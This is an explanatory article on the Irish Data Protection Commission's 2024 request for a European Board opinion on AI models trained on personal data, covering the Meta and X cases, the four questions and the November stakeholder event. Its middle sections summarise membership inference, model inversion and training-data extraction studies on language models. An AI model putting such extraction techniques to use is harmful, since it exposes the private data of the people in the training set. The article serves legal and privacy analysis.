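# The Irish Data Protection Commission's 2024 request for a European opinion on AI models and personal data

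## The Irish regulator and the Meta and X cases of 2024

On 4 September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position on how European data protection law applies to AI models trained on personal data. The Board responded in December with Opinion 28/2024, which set out criteria for regulators across Europe to use when assessing how companies build and run such models. The request matters because the DPC oversees many of the largest technology companies. That summer it had intervened against two of them, Meta and X, before European regulators had agreed whether a company may train a model on people's posts without first asking them.

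### The law and the regulators

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A post on a social network usually qualifies, even if its writer made it public. "Processing" covers nearly anything an organisation does with such data, including collecting, storing and deleting it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it has most of the legal duties.

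Under the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. The best known is consent, where the person agrees beforehand. Another is legitimate interests, which allows a controller to process data without consent where it needs to do so for its own interest or a third party's, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. Those people have a right to object. For a social network that wants to train a model, the choice between these two bases is roughly a choice between opt-in and opt-out, and most of the argument in 2024 was about that choice.

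National regulators, called supervisory authorities, enforce the GDPR. A company that operates across borders deals mainly with one of them, the lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. For most of the top US internet firms this is the DPC, because they run their EU operations from Ireland, according to Halpin's Reuters report on the X case. A DPC decision can therefore affect users throughout the EEA. The national authorities sit on the Board, which is responsible for keeping their application of the GDPR consistent. The Board issues opinions and can settle some disputes between authorities with binding decisions.

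### Meta's plan and the pause of June 2024

In March 2024 Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram across the EU and EEA, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta then announced the plan to users in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*. The company would rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and it would use data collected from its own users (first-party data) and data obtained elsewhere (third-party data).

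Meta's fullest account of the plan was Fratta's (2024) *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*. The training set would include public posts, comments, and photos with their captions, but not private messages between friends and family or anything from the accounts of Europeans under 18. From 22 May Meta sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails, each with a link to an objection form. It promised to honour all objections and, if a person objected before training began, to keep that person's data out of the current training round and later ones. Fratta defended the plan by arguing that models trained without European posts would handle Europe's languages and culture badly, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

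The new privacy policy was to take effect on 26 June, which gave users about five weeks' notice. Thomas Fuchs, the data protection regulator for the German city-state of Hamburg, publicly advised people with doubts to object before that date. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) explained that the timing mattered because a company cannot simply reverse the training once it has trained a large language model on personal data. According to the same notice, Meta also trained on data from third parties, so the plan affected people with no Meta account, and some of their data might already have gone into a model before they could object.

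On 6 June noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna chaired by the campaigner Max Schrems, filed complaints with the authorities of eleven countries, including Ireland, Germany, France and Norway. It asked each authority to open an urgency procedure under Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows an authority to impose a provisional halt and can lead to a decision by the Board for the whole EU. noyb (2024) argued that the EU's Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interests as Meta's basis for processing personal data for advertising, and that training was a broader use with a weaker justification. It also argued that "AI technology" is not a purpose, since the term could cover a chatbot or aggressive advertising, and that Meta should have asked some 400 million people for consent instead of making them object. noyb added that the objection form required people to give personal reasons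 and log in. Four days later Fratta described the same form as three clicks away and shorter than those of Meta's competitors.

The two sides also gave different accounts of which data were involved. noyb understood the new policy to cover all public and non-public user data that Meta had collected since 2007, except chats between individuals. Fratta described public content. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a privacy policy sets out what a company reserves the right to do, while Fratta was describing the training that Meta intended to start with. The DPC's statements refer only to public content shared by adults.

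noyb had harsh words for the DPC as well. Citing press reports, it accused the regulator of having made a "deal" with Meta that let the plan go ahead. The DPC's later chronology is hard to square with that: it reviewed Meta's first papers, identified a number of issues and communicated its concerns to the company. Neither its 2024 statement nor its 2025 one lists those concerns, however, so an outsider cannot tell how close they came to noyb's.

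Meta gave way after a meeting with the DPC, which the Hamburg regulator dates to 13 June. The DPC's statement the next day, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", which it said had followed intensive engagement between the two. Meta, however, said that the DPC had asked it to delay, on behalf of the European authorities. In an update to his statement, Fratta called this "a step backwards for European innovation" and for competition in AI development. He complained that the authorities had known of the plan since March and that Meta had incorporated their feedback. Without local data, he wrote, Meta could offer Europeans only a second-rate product, so it would not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being.

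Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also asked Meta to pause and review its plans, according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). It made its own request because the UK has left the EU and the DPC has no authority there. Fratta acknowledged that the delay would also give Meta time to deal with the ICO's requests.

The pause did not settle the legal basis for Meta's plan. In late June the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information noted that the European authorities were still working out whether legitimate interests could suffice or whether Meta needed explicit consent. It said a uniform European assessment was urgently needed. Meta resumed its plan only after the Opinion, with a start date of 27 May 2025.

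### X and the training of Grok

Unlike Meta, which had stopped before it began training, Elon Musk's social network X had already started when the DPC went to court. X offered its chatbot Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, to paying subscribers as an enhanced search tool. The controller for X's European users is a Dublin subsidiary, Twitter International Unlimited Company, which still uses the network's old name.

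X began processing the public posts of its EU and EEA users to train Grok on 7 May 2024. The company maintained that users could object from the start by making their accounts private or contacting it. It did not add a dedicated opt-out setting until 16 July, and some users did not receive it because of what X called "a technical mistake" in a letter to the DPC. These details come from RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data*, the fullest press account of the later court hearing, and from Halpin, who gives the exact dates. Euronews (2024) reported that users noticed the new setting during July.

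X and the DPC had corresponded at length about the training. According to the DPC, X refused to stop the processing or to postpone the next version of Grok, due in August. The DPC then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time. The section, as set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), allows the DPC to apply to the High Court where it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The court may then suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing for a set period or until a specified event. In more pressing cases the DPC may apply without notifying the company, but the resulting interim order lasts no more than seven working days. Orders under the section are meant to be temporary, "until steps or further steps are taken" under data protection law, so even a complete victory for the DPC would not necessarily have produced a final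 judgment on whether X had broken the GDPR.

The DPC chose to apply with notice to X. On 6 August its lawyers went before Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds, who agreed that the application was novel and let them serve papers on X at short notice, as The Journal's *High Court proceedings launched against X by Data Protection Commission* reported. The DPC dates the proceedings to 8 August, the day of the hearing. The DPC sought an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit X's use of its users' personal data for developing, training or refining any AI system, not only Grok. The regulator's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) described the case as the first of its kind by any lead authority.

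At the hearing on 8 August, X asked for more time. Its lawyers called the orders "draconian" and said that they could leave X unable to run its platform in the EU and EEA. They had received the papers only two days earlier, and they said that a proper defence would require complex technical evidence and probably an expert witness. They also said that X had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts for training. *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI*, an account by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the DPC's replies. The DPC said that the processing was not complex, however intricate the tool was. It was not persuaded by the percentage either, because processing has a very wide meaning in the GDPR. That limited point seems right, because the share of posts used in training does not measure how many X had collected or otherwise handled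 for the purpose. The court did not comment on the figure.

The DPC accepted that the safeguards X had used since July were adequate, according to Pinsent Masons. It complained that they had come too late for the people whose posts X had already processed.

Ms Justice Reynolds agreed "that there is an urgency to this application", in remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) later published. X seemed to have accepted that the extra safeguards were necessary, yet it had introduced them months after the processing began and had not given them to all users at once. Meanwhile, it was using the data from that period to train what she thought was the first version of Grok. According to Pinsent Masons, the court did not think a technical error was a sufficient excuse for a company that specialises in technology. The judge did not rule on whether X could rely on legitimate interests or whether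 an opt-out was enough.

She also made clear that X would get no adjournment without some form of undertaking, a formal promise to the court. X gave one the same day. It agreed that from 10.30 the next morning until the case came back in September, it would stop processing for AI training the European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August.

### Objections from both sides

X publicly attacked the order that the DPC was seeking. *X hit with Irish privacy complaint over data use for AI* (Kroet, 2024) quotes the company's statement that the order "singles out X without any justification". X said that it had worked openly with regulators on Grok since 2023 and had given them legal assessments. *X agrees to pause use of EU users' data for AI training* (Lomas, 2024) reproduces another passage of the statement, in which the company contrasted itself with firms that scrape the web for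 training data with no regard for privacy.

The charge of unequal treatment is weak. The DPC had asked Meta to delay two months earlier, and Google had agreed earlier in the year to postpone and change its Gemini chatbot after consulting the regulator, as Halpin reported. X was the only one of the three companies that the DPC took to court and, by the DPC's account, the one that had started training and then refused to stop.

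noyb attacked from the opposite direction. On 12 August it filed nine more complaints, this time against X, in Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. It alleged that X had fed the data of more than 60 million people into Grok without informing them or asking for consent. Neowin's *NOYB hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices* carries Schrems's verdict on the regulator, which he based on the oral hearing because the court papers were not public. The DPC, he said, was concerned with mitigation measures and a lack of cooperation, and "shies away from the core problem", the legality of the processing itself.

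Reports of the hearing partly support him. The argument in court centred on when the opt-out arrived and whom it reached, and a regulator that accepts the July safeguards as adequate does not appear to be insisting on consent. But the DPC's case did include a general claim that X's training breached the GDPR. The DPC had deferred that core problem, and its lawyers had told the court that they intended to refer the matter to the Board to clarify whether the processing was lawful.

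### The settlement of 4 September

When the case returned to court on 4 September, X's counsel offered a permanent undertaking in place of the temporary one. Under it, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, the data of EU and EEA users that X was to use for developing, refining and training Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024 "shall be deleted and not processed". Counsel said X had already deleted the data. The DPC consented, and Ms Justice Reynolds struck out the case without making any order. X had denied the claims throughout and admitted no breach.

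Some press reports made the promise sound broader than it was. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024) opened by reporting that X had agreed to stop using European users' personal information to train Grok, though its next paragraph gave the dates. The headline of Desmarais's *Irish court drops privacy case* said X had agreed never to use EU users' tweets for that purpose. The reported terms cover only data that X processed during a twelve-week period. In August, Halpin described this as data from before users could opt out, which probably explains the period's end date. Those terms did not prevent X from training on the posts of Europeans who had been offered the opt-out and had not used it. X's reaction in August fits this narrower reading. The company said it was pleased that people in the EU could keep using Grok and control their data "with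 a simple privacy setting".

The judge understood that X had already used some of the data for training, and deleting posts does not remove what a model has learned from them. None of the published accounts of the undertaking includes a term about models already trained. In August Lomas asked the DPC whether it would seek deletion of any unlawfully processed data, and later whether it had a legally binding assurance from X. A spokesman pointed to the undertaking given in court and declined to give further details. After the settlement, the law firm RPC concluded in *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* that X must delete the data and stop using it but has no obligation to delete models trained on it. RPC's conclusion rests on the terms as reported, since neither side has released the full text, but no other account contradicts it.

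Because the case was struck out under the settlement, no court ruled on whether X had needed consent for the training, or whether ten weeks without a dedicated opt-out had made the processing unlawful. The DPC later took up the lawfulness of the training in an inquiry, which its annual report for 2025 still listed as ongoing, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*.

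The DPC announced the end of the case and the Request in the same statement. The Request was for an opinion under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets a supervisory authority put to the Board any matter of general application or with effects in more than one member state. The Board does not rule on a company's conduct in such an opinion, although Desmarais reported that it would now decide whether X had broken the law. The DPC's lawyers had spoken in August of clarifying the lawfulness of X's processing, but by September the DPC was asking about AI models "across industry". It asked the Board to consider how far personal data are processed at the various stages of training and operating a model, and how to assess the legal basis on which a controller relies.

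Dale Sunderland, one of the two commissioners who then led the DPC, hoped that the opinion would make regulation consistent across Europe. He also said it would help the DPC deal with a number of complaints against a range of controllers about the training of AI models.

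## What the request said and the four questions it asked

The Request, formally titled *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board*, is four pages long and partly redacted. In its papers, the Board calls the DPC the IE SA, for Irish supervisory authority. Michael Veale, an academic whose work the DPC cited in the Request, obtained the text under the EU's rules on access to documents. The correspondence is public under the title *Irish DPC Request on AI Models referred to in Opinion 28/2024*.

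### Why the DPC asked, and why it could

The DPC made the request for mostly practical reasons. People in Ireland had complained to it about AI training, and other authorities had passed on complaints from elsewhere in the EEA. More and more companies were using AI models. Some authorities had considered the main issues and disagreed about them. The Board had no common position on which legal basis could support training, or on whether a finished model continues to process personal data.

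The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) was planning guidelines only on related subjects. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists these as anonymisation, pseudonymisation and the scraping of data for generative AI. The DPC argued that an agreed position would help with those guidelines and let authorities decide the complaints on the same basis.

The published text names no company, as the procedure requires, although the DPC had spent the summer dealing with Meta and X. The Board explained the procedure in internal guidance in 2019, later made it public (EDPB, 2022) and then reissued it with minor changes and a new appendix (EDPB, 2025). Any supervisory authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission may ask for an opinion under Article 64(2), but companies and members of the public may not. A live case can prompt a request, but the authority may refer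 only the underlying legal issue and must give written reasons.

The request must also meet one of the two conditions in Article 64(2). It must concern a matter of general application, which usually means an abstract question about how to interpret the GDPR, or a matter with actual effects, legal or otherwise, in more than one member state. The DPC argued that its questions met both conditions. They were "self-evidently of general application" because they affected every controller that trains a model on personal data or intends to, and effects in several countries were certain because so many controllers and people were involved. The Board accepted both arguments. It also confirmed that it had not already given an opinion on the matter, since an earlier opinion would have barred the request.

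### The definition of an AI model

The DPC defined an AI model as the product of applying training mechanisms to a set of training data. The definition covers language models, for example, but not programs made of hand-written rules. It includes both finished models and those their developers intend to train further. The DPC adopted this definition only to avoid misunderstanding and did not ask the Board to endorse it for other purposes. The EU's AI Act does not expressly define the term, but the Board considered the DPC's definition narrower than the Act's notion of a model.

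A model is also different from an AI system, which is the larger product built around it. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with a user interface, filters and perhaps a search tool. The difference matters for the DPC's questions because a system can process personal data even if the model inside it contains none.

The DPC limited the Request to the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and criminal justice authorities use personal data. It expressly excluded the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws, such as the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

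### Question 1: is a trained model personal data?

The DPC first asked whether a final model trained on personal data is "in all cases, considered not to meet the definition of personal data". A "yes" was unlikely, because a single counterexample is enough for a "no" and one is easy to find. The Board's example is a generative model that a developer trains further on recordings of one person so that it can mimic that person's voice. A "no" establishes only that some models are personal data and leaves open whether most are.

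The sub-questions were more useful. If the answer was yes, the DPC wanted to know at what stage of producing a model the processing of personal data stops, and how anyone can demonstrate that the finished model does not process personal data. It also asked whether anything could later make the model's operation no longer anonymous, and how to demonstrate the safeguards against that. In a footnote, it suggested that building a model into an AI system might make it possible to re-identify people in the training data.

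If the answer was no, the DPC asked "What are the circumstances in which that might arise?" and how to demonstrate the steps taken to keep the model from processing personal data. The word "that" is ambiguous. Grammatically, it seems to refer to a model that counts as personal data, but the Board took the DPC to be asking when a model may be anonymous. The difference matters little, because defining when a model is anonymous also defines when it is not, and the DPC asked about proof in both branches of the question.

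Elsewhere in the Request, the DPC asked whether erasing the source data mitigates any processing that continues in the model. The same question applied to the deletion X had just promised.

#### Two kinds of attack

The DPC pointed to membership inference and model inversion as evidence that models might hold personal data. It cited OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, and Veale, Binns and Edwards's *Algorithms that remember* (2018).

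In membership inference, someone who already has a person's data works out whether that person was in the training set, often by relying on a model's tendency to respond more confidently to examples it was trained on. The attacker recovers no new record, but a person's presence in the training set can itself reveal something about them. Researchers have carried out the attack on a model trained on hospital discharge data.

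Model inversion reconstructs some of the training data, with varying accuracy, by combining the model with other information about the people in it. Veale and colleagues describe how researchers recovered patients' genetic markers from models that choose doses of an anticoagulant, using some of the patients' demographic details. Other researchers reconstructed faces from a facial recognition system well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy.

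Veale and colleagues argued that a model open to inversion can be personal data, by analogy with pseudonymised data such as a table with codes in place of names. Such a table remains personal data under the GDPR because anyone with the key can restore the identities. In the analogy, the model is the table and the attacker's other information is the key. Different organisations can hold the model and the other information, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that one party need not hold everything needed to identify someone. The test is whether anyone has means of identification that are "reasonably likely to be used".

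They were cautious about this result. Making people's rights over a model depend on a security flaw seemed arbitrary to them, and they expected regulators to have trouble proving that a given model leaks. Their examples also predate today's large language models, for which the more obvious risk is that the model reproduces passages of its training text.

#### Hamburg's opposing view

Seven weeks before the Request, the Hamburg regulator (HmbBfDI) had taken the opposite position. It argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not processing under the GDPR.

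Hamburg's argument starts from tokens, the fragments that software splits text into before a model uses it. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that represent, among other things, how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. Hamburg argued that neither the fragments nor the numbers relate to Mia Müller, because the numbers reflect patterns across the whole training set. It contrasted both with identifiers that the Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which serve to identify a particular person or thing.

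The Hamburg data protection authority acknowledged that researchers had made language models reproduce training text, but argued that a match can be a coincidence and that reproduction typically takes a targeted attack. Such an attack requires expertise and access to the training data to check the result, and it may be illegal in Germany. The EU Court of Justice counts only lawful means of identification that do not involve disproportionate effort.

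In Hamburg's view, AI companies must still comply with the GDPR when they train models, and people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, though not for the model itself. This fits its June advice to Facebook and Instagram users to object before Meta started training, because if Hamburg is right, the model contains no personal data to erase afterwards.

Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. But Hamburg's conclusion was disputed from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called it controversial a week before the Request. In October the regulator for Baden-Württemberg, another German state, wrote that a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data in AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance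 on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

#### How much models can reproduce

The token argument is the weaker part of Hamburg's case. Like tokens, single letters contain no information about anyone, but a document made of them can. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that the format in which a model encodes information does not affect whether that information is personal data. The better test is whether someone can recover the original text, and how much effort that would take.

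Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this in a way that deals with Hamburg's point about coincidence. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passages of 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely the model was to continue with exactly the next 50. They compared the results with those for a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have memorised. In *The Da Vinci Code*, passages covering 68.5% of the text scored higher than any original passage in the newer book, so the researchers counted them as memorised. Much less was extractable in practice, with the model almost certain to produce the exact words within 100,000 attempts for 12.3% of the book.

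Coincidence cannot explain that result, but a bestseller is not representative of personal data, because its text probably occurs many times in a training set and models memorise repeated text more readily than a post that occurs once. Cooper and colleagues also tested another model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia articles from its training data, and it reproduced only 0.74% of the 50-token passages. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google observed no personal information in the text it classed as memorised, which fits Hamburg's position better.

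*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared targeted attacks, which used prompts copied from training documents, with prompts made of ordinary sentences. The models tested had not yet had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Between 0.4% and 2.8% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, compared with 9.0% to 13.6% when it came from a training document. Hamburg was therefore right that deliberate extraction works much better, but models can also reproduce training text by accident. Whether a particular model holds personal data seems to be a factual question about that model, so no single answer can settle it for all models.

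### Questions 2 and 3: legitimate interests

In its second question, about training, the DPC asked how a controller that relies on legitimate interests to create, update or develop a model should demonstrate that this legal basis is appropriate. It also asked what the controller should consider when balancing its own interests against those of the people concerned, and it wanted separate answers for first-party and third-party data.

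Separating the two cases makes sense because a social network can notify its users and offer them an objection form. A company that scrapes websites often has no contact with the people whose data it collects, and they may never learn about it. The DPC also pointed out that the GDPR covers scraped public data.

The DPC assumed in its wording that the controller already relies on legitimate interests. noyb had complained that Meta and X should have asked for consent instead. The DPC had described the problem more broadly in its introduction, noting the lack of agreement on "what legal basis might be relied upon" for training, but its questions left out consent. Although the DPC asked how to make the case for legitimate interests, the Board could still have replied that no controller could justify such training on that basis.

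The third question was the same as the second, but for personal data processed after training, within a model or a system that contains one. It had no sub-questions and did not distinguish first-party from third-party data. It would have mattered even if the Board had agreed with Hamburg, because people type personal data into chatbots and chatbots produce statements about people. A controller needs a legal basis for that processing whether or not the model itself contains personal data.

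### Question 4: the effect of unlawful training

Finally, the DPC asked how, if at all, using unlawfully processed personal data to create, update or develop a model affects the lawfulness of using the model later. It asked for one answer for when the model, alone or as part of a system, processes personal data, and another for when neither the model nor the system does.

The answer to question 1 determines how an authority chooses between these cases. If some trained models are personal data, the authority must first examine the particular model. If none were, later use could fall under the GDPR only because of the surrounding system.

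Suppose a company trains a model on people's posts without a valid legal basis. If others can extract some of those posts with reasonable effort, the company is still processing data it should not have used, and the authority must decide whether it may continue. If nobody can, and the system around the model processes no personal data either, the GDPR may not apply to the model's later use. A developer that broke the law during training therefore has a strong incentive to prove that its model is anonymous, so the sub-questions about proof in question 1 are especially important.

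Hamburg's data protection authority had already said that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. Its example was a company that deploys another developer's model, and it held only the developer responsible for the violation. The DPC's question also covers a developer that keeps using its own model, an issue X's undertaking had left open.

### What the DPC did not ask

The EDPB listed five subjects that it would not analyse in the Opinion, although they might still matter for AI models: sensitive data, automated decision-making, compatibility of purposes, data protection impact assessments and data protection by design. The DPC had not asked about any of them directly.

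Sensitive data is probably the most serious omission. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data about matters such as health, religion and political opinions unless an exception applies. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. A large collection of public posts will almost certainly contain such items. Article 9 makes an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the Court requires a clear affirmative act showing that the person intended to give the general public access. A company could therefore satisfy every condition for legitimate interests and still breach Article 9.

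Compatibility of purposes matters most for first-party data. For example, a social network collects posts to run its service, and Article 6(4) sets criteria for deciding whether a new purpose, such as training a model, is compatible with the original one. Controllers must carry out impact assessments before high-risk processing, and these would have been an obvious place to record the evidence the DPC wanted from them.

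These omissions narrowed the result because the EDPB is bound by the questions in a request, as it notes in the 2025 appendix to its guidance. In the DPC's defence, the EDPB also recommends there that a request generally cover a single issue because the time for an opinion is short, and the DPC had already asked four broad questions.

The appendix also advises against double negatives and against questions that allow only a case-by-case answer without showing how to do the analysis. Question 1 comes close to both, because it asks whether models never meet the definition, and answering "no" means that some do. The Board commissioned this advice on 28 October 2024, while it was working on the Opinion. The advice does not mention the Request, so any connection between them is a guess.

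It is fairer to criticise the DPC for which subjects it chose than for how many. Whether a social network may train on its users' public posts depends on both Article 9 and legitimate interests, so an opinion that analyses only legitimate interests cannot settle the question.

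## From filing to vote, including the stakeholder event of November 2024

About thirty data protection authorities had roughly three months to agree on an answer to the DPC, and a few had already publicly taken opposing positions. They also had to decide whether to consult anyone outside the Board first.

### The timetable

Article 64(3) of the GDPR gives the Board eight weeks to adopt an opinion and allows six more if the subject is complex. The DPC filed the Request on 4 September 2024. According to the chronology in the Opinion, the file was complete on 13 September, and the Board's secretariat circulated it to the members on 16 September. The eight weeks ran from that second date and would have ended on 11 November. The Board used the extension, which moved the deadline to 23 December. The Board's chair, Anu Talus, gave the same deadline in a letter to the European Commission's AI Office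 (Talus (2024), in *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement*).

The starting date mattered because fourteen weeks counted from the day of filing would have ended on 11 December, six days before the Board voted.

Some news reports give a different date for the Request. Armangau (2024), in *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use*, placed it in November, perhaps confusing it with the stakeholder event.

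### The decision to consult

The Board often asks the public to comment on its guidelines after adopting a first version. Opinions under Article 64(2) leave little time for that. On 17 September, the day after the file was circulated, the secretariat told the members that several stakeholders had written to urge a public consultation on the Request. The members postponed the decision until October, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *96th Plenary meeting* (2024).

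EDPB members discussed whether to consult stakeholders again on 7 and 8 October. The minutes of the EDPB's *97th Plenary meeting* (2024) record a worry that, with such short deadlines, powerful stakeholders might be able to respond while others could not. A majority nevertheless decided to hold a remote consultation event, because of AI's exceptional effect on society and the particular value of outside knowledge about a fast-moving technology. They specified that the decision set no precedent. The minutes do not give the vote count.

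At the same meeting the Board adopted general guidelines on legitimate interests and opened them to public comment for six weeks. It also adopted an Article 64(2) opinion, requested by Denmark, on companies that process data for others, and the minutes contain no record of a consultation on it. The Board therefore made an exception by holding an event for the opinion on AI models, but it still offered much less consultation than it did for guidelines.

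Talus told the members in October that they would next discuss a general approach to Article 64(2) opinions, including whether to consult the public on them. The members unanimously approved a mandate for best practices at the EDPB's *98th Plenary meeting* (2024), which the minutes date to 4 November, not 28 October. The minutes' description of the mandate no longer mentions consultation. One member had proposed this work in March 2024, so the Request cannot have prompted it.

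The Board adopted the best practices in December 2025 as the appendix to its guidance on Article 64(2). The members also adopted a template for reporting publicly on the results of consultations, including those held early in drafting. The minutes of that meeting, which the EDPB (2026) approved the following month, contain nothing about when to consult on an opinion, including whether the members settled on a general rule.

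### The call for participants

The EDPB (2024) announced the event on Friday 11 October and said registration would open the following Tuesday at 10 a.m. Its *Call for expression of interest to participate in the stakeholder event* (2024) was open to associations, NGOs, companies, law firms and academics, with one participant per organisation and no more than 150 in total. The Board asked for people with technical knowledge. It would generally register applicants in the order they applied, but reserved the right to favour some for their relevance or to ensure a diversity of views.

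An update to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on ‘AI models’* (2024) shows that registration closed on the day it opened. This partly supports the worry the members had discussed a week earlier. An organisation with staff who follow the Board's announcements could apply within hours, but a small charity that missed Friday's notice probably could not. The Board could partly correct for this by choosing among applicants, but only among those who had applied in time.

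Talus called the event public, while the news service MLex called it a closed-door workshop in *EU privacy board's opinion on AI models' data processing questioned* (2024). MLex's description is more accurate, since anyone with relevant expertise could apply but only selected participants could join.

The event took place online on 5 November, in two sessions. *EDPB Consultation on AI Models* (2024), a notice announcing that the law professor Theodore Christakis would take part, sets out the subjects. The first was how to evaluate technically whether a model trained on personal data still processes such data. The second was legitimate interests. The Board asked mainly about weighing the controller's interest against people's rights, and about measures that could tip the balance in the controller's favour, rather than about whether the controller needs the processing.

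No full record of the discussion appears to be public. The Board released four documents in early 2025 in response to an access request, but the correspondence in *Protocol of stakeholder event on “AI models” (4th Nov 24)* (Ketterer, 2025) does not show what they contain. The most detailed account is by a participant, the legal scholar Mikolaj Barczentewicz, who published *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* (2024) on the day of the event. He did not name the other speakers, and he was firmly on one side of the argument, so his summaries of his opponents need some caution.

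### Arguments about what a model contains

Participants in the first session largely repeated the dispute between Hamburg and its critics over whether a trained language model stores personal data. NGO representatives described an arms race between protecting such data and finding new ways to extract it from models, and concluded that the only reliable solution was not to train on personal data. Barczentewicz thought this would amount to a ban on large language models.

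Participants also disagreed about whether to count only tests of a model's normal, intended use or also tests involving hacking and adversarial prompts. The "reasonably likely" test from *Breyer* can cover a well-known attack that takes few resources, but not every attack that is theoretically possible, so neither position fits it very well.

Barczentewicz argued that personal data in a model's output do not prove that the model contained them, because the user may have put them in the prompt or the model may have produced a plausible guess. Asked about a "John Smith" with a senior job title, for example, a model may describe a man of a certain age. He accepted that models do memorise facts about public figures, and sometimes about private people who appear often in the training data. But he knew of no technique that would find all such cases, or even most. Testers could find isolated examples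 without learning whether these were rare exceptions or signs of wider memorisation.

This was a good practical objection in 2024, but it is somewhat weaker now. The method that Cooper and colleagues later applied to books can produce a rate as well as examples, but it requires the original text. A developer has its training data and can run such a test on a large sample, which an outsider usually cannot do, and this is one reason to expect the evidence from the developer.

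Another participant argued that regulators should look at outliers rather than at what is statistically likely, and gave the example of a journalist who had reported on criminal cases and whom a model then associated with crime. On this view, a handful of such people would be enough for the GDPR to apply to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Barczentewicz objected that a law read so broadly would cover almost everything and lose credibility. His objection concerns the consequences of the reading more than its correctness. The GDPR sets no minimum number of people, and the harm to the journalist is no smaller because the model is large. But this does not mean that every part of the model's operation has to be treated as processing the journalist's data. The two sides seem not to have addressed each other's point.

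Several participants pointed out that the discussion was nearly all about language models. A model that reads medical scans raises different problems, and the DPC's definition covered both kinds of model.

### Arguments about legitimate interests

Participants in the second session mainly discussed costs and timing. Industry participants said that retraining a model each time someone objected would be technically difficult and disproportionately expensive. Civil society groups replied that companies that profit from AI must also pay the cost of respecting people's rights.

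Industry generally preferred to let people opt out before training starts, as Meta had offered. Privacy advocates countered that Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to processing already under way, and that moving the objection to before training would defeat its purpose. A company can offer both, however. An early opt-out is probably more useful to a person than a later one, as Hamburg's advice to Meta's users implied. It becomes a problem if people have no other chance to object, especially if a company has scraped their data.

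Privacy International took a harder line in its *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* than most of what Barczentewicz reported. The charity told the Board that companies had trained their models without an adequate legal basis and that the models could not uphold people's rights. It argued that the general nature of AI models makes it difficult to rely on legitimate interests. This is a serious point, because it is hard to weigh an interest, or decide whether the processing is necessary for it, when the model's uses are still open. The charity also called scraping "invisible processing", said that opt-outs put the burden on the wrong party, and doubted that output filters were adequate. It rejected reliance on unproven techniques such as machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

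Several people at the event questioned the Board's framing of the session. They said that measures such as using less personal data, or replacing it with synthetic data, belong to the necessity test and not to the weighing of interests. The distinction can change the result, because a developer that uses real people's posts when synthetic data would achieve the same purpose fails the necessity test before any weighing begins. If using synthetic data were only one factor in the weighing, the developer could try to make up for not using it with other measures, such as a better objection form.

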